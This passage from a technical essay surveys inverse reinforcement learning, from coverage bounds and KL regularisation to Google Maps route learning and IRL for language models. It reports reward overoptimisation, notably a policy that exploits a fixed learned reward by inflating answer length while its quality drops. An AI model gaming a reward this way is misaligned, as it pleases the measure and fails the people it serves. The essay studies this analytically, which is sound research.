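The first inequality holds because r̂ is never higher than the true reward, and the second because π̂ is the best policy under r̂. The last holds because the recordings cover the expert's trips, so r̂ is close to the true reward on those trips. Recordings of the expert alone are therefore enough to find a policy that performs nearly as well as she does.

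This result is weaker than it looks because it assumes that she is optimal and applies only to the environment where she gave the demonstrations. In the two-state problem, the penalty makes the unvisited move look very bad, so the robot stays, as it would if it copied her. The result also requires many demonstrations. When the recordings are the expert's own trips, the bound of Zhao and colleagues falls to order H³S·ln N/ε². With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ln N at about 100 and ε = 2, a twentieth of the range of total reward, that is about 20 million demonstrations, ignoring constants and other logarithms. The behaviour-cloning bound of Foster and colleagues gives about 444,000 for the same loss, even with a separate policy for each step. The IRL bound is larger partly because it covers all feasible rewards at once, and it doesn't identify which of them is hers.

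### When a planner leaves the data

Without a penalty, a planner tends to choose actions whose rewards the learner has overestimated. Suppose the expert's action is worth 0 and every alternative is worth −1. The learner knows the value of the expert's action, but its estimates for the alternatives have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10 alternatives, the chance that at least one looks better than the expert's action is 21%. With 100 it is 90%, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. The estimates are equally accurate in all three cases, so a learned reward that works with a planner that considers few actions can fail with one that considers many.

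In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for rewards learned from comparisons. They used a large reward model in place of people, so they could score every result against the "true" reward. As they optimised a policy harder against a learned reward, the true score rose and then fell while the learned score kept improving.

More recently, in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) inferred the rewards of simulated users from their behaviour in RecSim, a simulated recommendation service. They then offered each user less and less of their favourite genre, which pushed the users into states that were rare in their data. For two existing methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, the return of the resulting policies fell by about 17 percentage points for each additional 10% of time spent in states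 missing from the user's data. The users followed a formula and the true rewards were known, so the experiment isolates the effect of coverage but doesn't include the errors that real people would add.

One common safeguard is to penalise the planner for moving away from a reference policy, such as one trained to imitate the demonstrations. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, the best policy over complete texts has the form

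π(text) ∝ π_ref(text) · exp(r̂(text)/λ).

If the learned rewards span a range R, no text becomes more than e^(R/λ) times as likely as under the reference. With R = 2 and λ = 1, that factor is 7.4, and lowering λ to 0.2 raises it to about 22,000. Regularisation therefore limits how much coverage the planner needs, but it also limits how far the planner can improve.

In the example with 1,000 bad alternatives, the planner's behaviour depends heavily on λ. Suppose the reference policy picks the expert's action 99% of the time and splits the other 1% equally among the alternatives. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be around 0.62. With λ = 0.2, the planner picks a bad action well under 1% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it does so more than 70% of the time. The demonstrations don't show where between these values the planner starts to fail often. Swamy and colleagues add that the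 benefit of keeping a policy close to a behaviour-cloned one depends on the problem, and that doing so can introduce compounding errors.

A more direct remedy is to collect new data where the planner goes. In the bound of Zhao and colleagues, online exploration did this and replaced a coefficient that could be infinite with the number of actions. New trips reveal the transition probabilities, but a person still has to say what she would do in the new states or judge the results. Comparisons suit this better than demonstrations, because she can judge a trip she would never have made herself.

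### Rewards that transfer to new environments

Changing the environment also makes the planner go beyond what the data cover. Demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert in one environment determine only some combinations of rewards, and demonstrations in a second environment can determine others. In the delivery robot example, the street reward is y = −0.2, the courtyard reward is x = −0.9, and the operator has β = 1.

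1. In normal conditions she takes the street on 67% of trips. The log-odds give y − x = 0.7.
2. When roadworks double the time on the street, she takes it on 62% of trips. The log-odds give 2y − x = 0.5.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives y = −0.2, and so x = −0.9.

Both environments are needed to determine these levels. Using both, a planner can work out when she would switch routes, for instance if the roadworks got worse.

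The environments have to differ enough to give an accurate estimate of y. With 1,000 trips in each, the standard error of y is about 0.09. If the roadworks had added only 10% to the time on the street, the second equation would give 1.1y − x, and the standard error would be about 0.95. Reducing it to 0.09 would then take roughly 100 times as many trips.

Villin and colleagues turn this into a method for choosing environments. For each one, they calculate how strongly the soft-optimal policy responds to a change in each direction of the reward weights. A direction with no response is invisible there, and demonstrations can't reveal it. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly asks for demonstrations in the one that would add most to what it knows. If the environments together reveal d_U directions, the value lost in any target environment is at most of order

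d* · d_U / (number of demonstrations) + B² · g,

up to logarithmic factors. Here d* is a measure of dimension adjusted for noise, B limits the size of the weights, and g measures how much the target depends on directions that none of the available environments reveals. The first term shrinks with more data. The second doesn't, so a designer can reduce it only by adding a different kind of environment.

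The experiments used small simulated problems and experts whose behavior was computed. The table shows the value lost in the worst of 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The ten training environments were either all quite different from one another or a mix of similar and different ones.

| Method | All different | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments actively | 0.029 | 0.126 |
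| IRL, cycling through environments | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Active choice helped most with the mixture, where cycling wastes demonstrations on redundant environments. In the last two rows, a reward inferred in one environment transferred worse than a policy copied there, although transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward. In these tests, IRL had an advantage only with demonstrations from several environments.

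The active method also often chose mazes with unreachable goals. The simulated expert wandered through these at random, which revealed that all the reachable squares had the same reward. A person would more likely look for the exit or give up, and a learner that assumed random wandering would misinterpret that behavior. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature. They extend the guarantee to other experts by adding an error term proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

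Asking one person to repeat a task under many conditions may be impractical. Tran and colleagues instead pool data from many people in one environment. They assume that people's choice probabilities are built from k shared patterns, with different weights for each person. Suppose commuters differ only in how much they care about speed and quiet. If a commuter has never used a station, other people's choices there can still help predict hers, because her two weights can be estimated from her choices elsewhere.

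Coverage depends on who visits a state as well as how often it is visited. If everyone who uses the station cares only about speed, we can't learn from their choices how a commuter who loves quiet would behave there. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations from the simulated agents who contributed most to one shared pattern. The error in that pattern grew as they deleted more, and grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting the pattern. With 128 agents and 500 decisions each, the correlation between learned and true rewards in states an agent had never visited was 0.78 in the recommendation service, compared with 0.18 for a method that learned each agent's reward separately. In a simulated driving task, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.74.

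However, pooling people doesn't remove the ambiguity of having only one environment. Tran and colleagues resolve it by assuming that, in every state, a weighted average of each person's rewards over the available actions equals a value the learner knows in advance. For the robot, assuming that the street and courtyard rewards average to zero would turn y − x = 0.7 into y = 0.35 and x = −0.35. Both would be 0.55 too high. The robot would still choose correctly in normal conditions, but it would treat a longer stay on the street as a benefit when the operator considers it a cost. Data from a few weeks of roadworks would correct this, but data from more commuters or more trips wouldn't.

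## What happened when deep networks inferred rewards from demonstrations

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues inferred a reward for the world's roads from 110 million trips that people made using Google Maps navigation. They believed theirs was the largest published study of IRL in the real world. The road network has about 200 million states, each a segment of road. The baseline was a hand-tuned reward that combined predicted travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

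Barnes and colleagues report that the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the driver's own route on 49.6% of test drives worldwide, compared with 42.8% for the baseline, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could study only in some regions, the relative gain was 24.1%. The average overlap between planned and actual driving routes rose from 69% to 72%. All of these figures measure behaviour, since nobody knows the drivers' true rewards.

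### Why the road network was manageable

Because the learner has the map and a turn always leads to the same road, it needs no samples of the environment. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best route under any reward, so planning takes little computation. Training the final model still took 1.4 GPU-years.

The reward is also far simpler than the policy. A road has the same reward whatever the destination, so even a full table of rewards needs only one number for each of about 360 million moves between segments. A table of the policy's choices would need one for each combination of move and destination, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ numbers.

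Shared features helped less than the structural view would suggest. Barnes and colleagues compared several forms of reward in nine cities.

| Reward | Weights in the worldwide version | Exact matches, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | not reported | 42.7% |
| Linear in road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on the same features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One weight per move | 360 million | 49.3% |
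| Neural network plus one weight per move | 360 million | 50.3% |

The network improved on the linear reward by less than a percentage point. More than half of the total gain came from the weights for individual roads, which are learned separately. These weights are close to a tabular reward, and there was enough data to estimate them. A typical drive covers about 100 segments, so there were roughly 30 passes per weight on average, though far fewer on quiet roads. Barnes and colleagues started the weights at zero and penalised their size, so the reward for a road with little data still depends mostly on its features.

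Accuracy was nearly constant across regions with different numbers of states. The tabular bounds imply that a region with more states needs more data, but larger regions may also have had more trips, so this result doesn't test the bounds directly.

### How well the model of the driver fitted

The usual soft-optimal model can fail on a road network. Suppose each extra segment doubles the number of possible routes. If each segment has a reward of −1, adding one makes a route e⁻¹, or 0.37, times as likely, so the combined weight of all routes of a given length is multiplied by 0.74 per added segment. If the reward is −0.5, the multiplier is 1.21, so longer detours outweigh shorter routes and the model predicts that the driver never arrives. Barnes and colleagues proved the general condition for this failure and avoided it with careful starting values and stopping rules.

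They also propose a model in which drivers weigh all options over the next few moves and assume the best route after that. With the largest reward model and a horizon of ten moves, it matched 50.3% of drives in the nine cities, compared with 50.1% for the full soft-optimal model. A method that compares the driver's route with a single best route matched 46.8%. Allowing for noisy choices therefore made much more difference than the exact form of the noise. Driving is the kind of narrow task for which Christiano expected a simple model of errors to work.

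Some of the learned weights correct errors in the map rather than reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The learner gave the gated segment a large positive weight, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. If somebody corrected the map, the same weight would make the road look too attractive. The trips may also partly reflect the app's suggestions, because people made them while it was giving directions.

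Barnes and colleagues also trained a separate reward for each region, and accuracy dropped when they tested these rewards in other regions. They attribute this to local preferences, but rewards that had learned to fit errors in the local map would cause the same drop.

### Four tests with language models

In text generation, the transitions are known too, but no algorithm can search all possible answers for the best one. Researchers therefore usually start from a language model that already writes well. They compare IRL with supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that trains the model to predict the demonstrated answers.

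*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for summaries, maths problems and translation. For chatbot answers, *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward together with the policy. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a reward that depends on only eight features of an answer. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) try to recover a reward they had used to train a language model.

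| Study | Demonstrations | Weights in the language model | Assumed expert | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | reference answers from four datasets, the largest with 285 million | 250 million to 3 billion | soft-optimal for each token | supervised fine-tuning |
| Li and colleagues | 10,000 or 50,000 chat answers | 1.4 or 7 billion | soft-optimal, relative to an existing model | supervised fine-tuning and a self-play method |
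| Wiliński and colleagues | 500 or 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model | 3 or 4 billion | no choice model; a classifier separates expert answers from the model's own | supervised fine-tuning |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | answers from a model trained to avoid toxic text, with a pool of 1,500 sentences | 70 or 410 million | prefers its answers to the alternatives by a margin | the original trained model |

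### Rewards hidden in a fine-tuned model

For each token in a demonstration, Wulfmeier and colleagues minimise

−ln π(a | s) + λ · (ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ v(s′))².

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the implied reward, up to scale, in the form Belomestny and colleagues use. The second term keeps this reward small, and setting λ to zero leaves only fine-tuning. The method doesn't need to solve a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. On Google's T5 models, an update took 4% to 44% longer than with fine-tuning.

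Wulfmeier and colleagues found small gains in task performance and more varied answers. They tested the reward by using it to rank the model's answers and comparing that ranking with standard metrics. The rank correlation was 0.64 for one measure of summary quality, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for maths, while the correlations for rewards from plain fine-tuning were close to zero. The summary and translation metrics measure overlap with a reference text, so the higher correlations show mainly that the reward tracks similarity to the demonstrations. The maths metric depends on whether the final number is correct, and the reward predicted this much less well.

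*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, ordinary token-level fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL. It extracts a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model and uses these rewards for reinforcement learning. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) uses a similar reward, the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under the fine-tuned model than under the original one.

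A small example shows why retraining with such a reward is a weak test of it. Suppose the original model chooses between answers A and B with equal probability, and the fine-tuned model picks A 80% of the time. The log ratios are ln 1.6 for A and ln 0.4 for B. If we train the original model on this reward, with a penalty of weight 1 for moving away from where it started, the best policy picks A 80% of the time, exactly as the fine-tuned model does. The best policy would match any fine-tuned model in this way, good or bad. If we start from the fine-tuned model instead, the best policy picks A 94% of the time. That may help if fine-tuning hadn't gone far enough, but it also exaggerates any mistakes fine-tuning introduced.

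### Learning the reward and policy together

Li and colleagues fit a reward so that the best policy under it, with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, makes the demonstrations likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as fine-tuning with the extra constraint that the policy must be optimal under some reward. But the previous example shows that almost every policy meets this constraint if the reward can take any form, so the constraint changes the result only if something limits the reward.

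Li and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers, only one of which appears in the data. Fine-tuning gives that answer a probability of 100%. If rewards can range only from 0 to R, the IRL solution gives it

exp(R/β) / (2 + exp(R/β)),

where β is now the weight of the penalty. For R/β = 2 this is 79%, so the other two answers keep about 11% each. A looser limit on the reward brings the result closer to fine-tuning.

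In Li and colleagues' first experiment, a separate reward model scored a large set of chat answers, and they kept the best 10,000 as demonstrations. A 1.4-billion-weight model trained on these with IRL scored higher than one fine-tuned on them. However, the same reward model scored both the
demonstrations and the results, so the test shows only that IRL moved the policy further towards answers that reward model scores highly. Li and colleagues also took pairs of answers that people had compared, and trained only on the preferred ones. On held-out pairs, the IRL policies gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, while the fine-tuned policy did the opposite. This is better evidence that the method learns something about human preferences, though it tests the policy's probabilities and not a reward on its own.

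Li and colleagues' second method, which uses an implicit reward and 50,000 demonstrations, raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, an earlier method that trains a model to favour demonstrations over its own answers, reached 61.02. For the smaller model, the best average was 37.69, compared with 37.27 for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a stationary point, but they say it isn't clear what policy this is.

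*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also learns a reward from demonstrations without any preference data. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) combines demonstrations with preference data and reports better results than existing methods, both on language models and on simulated robots.

### A learned reward that made the model worse

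Wiliński and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from those of the model they want to improve. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that it came from GPT-5.1. The features include the answer's length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The researchers fit one reward for adult users and another for children.

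The classifier was accurate but only moderately useful for choosing between answers. It ranked a random GPT-5.1 answer above a random answer from another model 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 answers from that other model, its choice beat a random alternative in 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Telling two models apart is a different task from judging which of one model's answers is better, and the 16 answers were often similar.

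Training a policy on the reward could make its answers considerably worse. Fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations gave Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, a win rate of 79.0% against its original version, as judged by another language model. Further training on a fixed reward reduced the win rate to 58.1%. The fixed reward favoured long answers, and the average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. For adult users, the effect of this growth on the classifier's length terms alone would multiply the estimated odds that an answer came from GPT-5.1 by about ten, ignoring interactions with other features. By the end of training, the classifier usually gave the policy's answers a higher reward than GPT-5.1's.

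When the researchers kept refitting the classifier to the policy's latest answers, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate rose to 85.8%. Leaving length out of the features also prevented the problem, and the win rate was 83.7% even with a fixed reward. The failure therefore came from poor coverage and the choice of features, and more GPT-5.1 answers of normal length might not have prevented it.

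Wiliński and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Sun and van der Schaar that uses a fixed classifier to distinguish a fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Sun and van der Schaar used it to select among several answers and left repeated adversarial training for future work. Selection limits how far a model can exploit a fixed reward, because it only chooses from answers the model already produces.

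### Recovering a reward that the researchers knew

Joselowitz and colleagues trained small language models with a reward for non-toxic text, then tried to recover the reward from the models' answers. They kept the network's features fixed and fitted only a linear layer on top, which is the setting closest to the theory for linear rewards. The recovered rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly with the smaller model and 89% with the larger, slightly better than the original reward. These scores measure agreement with toxicity labels, so a higher score doesn't mean that the recovered reward is closer to the original.

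The task was also easier than inferring a reward from behaviour alone. The learner received non-toxic answers from the trained model paired with toxic answers from the earlier one, so whoever chose the pairs already knew that the reward concerned toxicity.

Joselowitz and colleagues then trained language models on the recovered rewards. The table shows the probability that these models produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

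| Reward used in training | 70 million weights | 410 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Good recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Poor recovered reward | 16.5% | 23.6% |

Training the smaller model on a good recovered reward worked about as well as training it on the original, while training it on a poor one was worse than no further training. The poor rewards came from demonstrators whose training had gone badly, and the smaller model's poor reward classified sentences no better than chance. The larger model's results are less informative because even the original reward reduced its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

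The data also left the reward ambiguous. Joselowitz and colleagues kept a version of the reward from each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly rewarded non-toxic text and others mainly penalised toxic text. All the demonstrations came from a model trained on a single reward, so this variety must come from what the data and the fitting method leave open, although the researchers consider it a strength that reflects different human preferences. The variety would matter when training a policy, because a reward with larger differences between texts moves the policy further under the same penalty.

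### Results with more demonstrations

The theory predicts that eight times as many demonstrations should cut an error to an eighth if it follows the 1/n rate, or to about a third if it follows the 1/√n rate. Three of these studies vary the amount of data, but none of their curves shows the error in the reward or the divergence from the expert, so they can't confirm either rate.

Wulfmeier and colleagues trained T5 on subsets of two datasets and found that IRL kept its advantage at every size. On the smallest subsets of a news summary dataset, fine-tuning began to overfit and its scores fell during training, while IRL remained stable. Because IRL and maximum likelihood are equivalent for the same class of rewards when transitions are deterministic, IRL's stability probably comes from the penalty on large rewards.

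Wiliński and colleagues report win rates for two amounts of data.

| Method | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| IRL from the original model | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| IRL after fine-tuning | 65.5% | 85.8% |

Starting from the original model, IRL did better than fine-tuning with 500 demonstrations and worse with 4,000. We'd expect this from a small class of rewards, which needs little data to fit but can't capture everything in the demonstrations. But two dataset sizes aren't enough to tell how fast performance improves apart from the limit it approaches, and the larger dataset also gave the policy more prompts to train on.

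Removing length from the features made a bigger difference than adding data. With 4,000 demonstrations, it raised the result for IRL from the original model by 12.5 percentage points, to 84.6%, while going from 500 to 4,000 demonstrations had added only 7.5. The learned weights didn't always help. Training the original model on a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores gave 72.4%, about the same as IRL with all eight features. After fine-tuning, though, the plain average reached only 73.8%, compared with 85.8% for IRL.

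In a simplified test by Joselowitz and colleagues, adding demonstrations could even make the results worse. The demonstrations were sentences ending in either a toxic or a non-toxic adjective. Adding toxic examples raised the precision of the recovered reward from 0.64 to a peak of 0.74, but adding non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones lowered it. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory assumes that new samples come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the researchers changed the mix of toxic and non-toxic examples.

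### What good imitation shows about the reward

In adversarial methods like the one Wiliński and colleagues use, the better the policy imitates the expert, the less information the final reward contains. If the policy matched the expert perfectly, no classifier could tell the policy's answers from the expert's, and the reward would be the same for every answer. With refitting, the classifier ended up ranking the expert's answer above the policy's only about 54% of the time, close to chance. A designer who wants to train another model needs a reward that works without refitting.

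Good route matching is stronger evidence, because the planner has to combine the learned rewards into routes between many different places. It still doesn't show whether a learned reward means that people like a road or corrects an error in the map.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a reward from an expert's worked solutions, then uses it to train a model, choose between answers and locate mistakes in the reasoning. A reward that only recognised the expert's style would probably be bad at locating mistakes. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward as a program, which people can read and check. They report accurate rewards and strong policies in simulated robot control, a grid world and tasks on Android phones, including when compared with reinforcement learning on the benchmarks'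 true rewards.

Road data could provide a stronger test even though the drivers' true rewards are unknown. When a new bridge opens, researchers could use a reward fitted beforehand to predict which drivers will switch to it. The Google Maps model's weights for individual roads couldn't help, because the bridge wouldn't have one yet. The prediction would rely on features that roads share, such as travel time and road type, and its accuracy would depend on whether the learner had correctly inferred how much drivers care about them.
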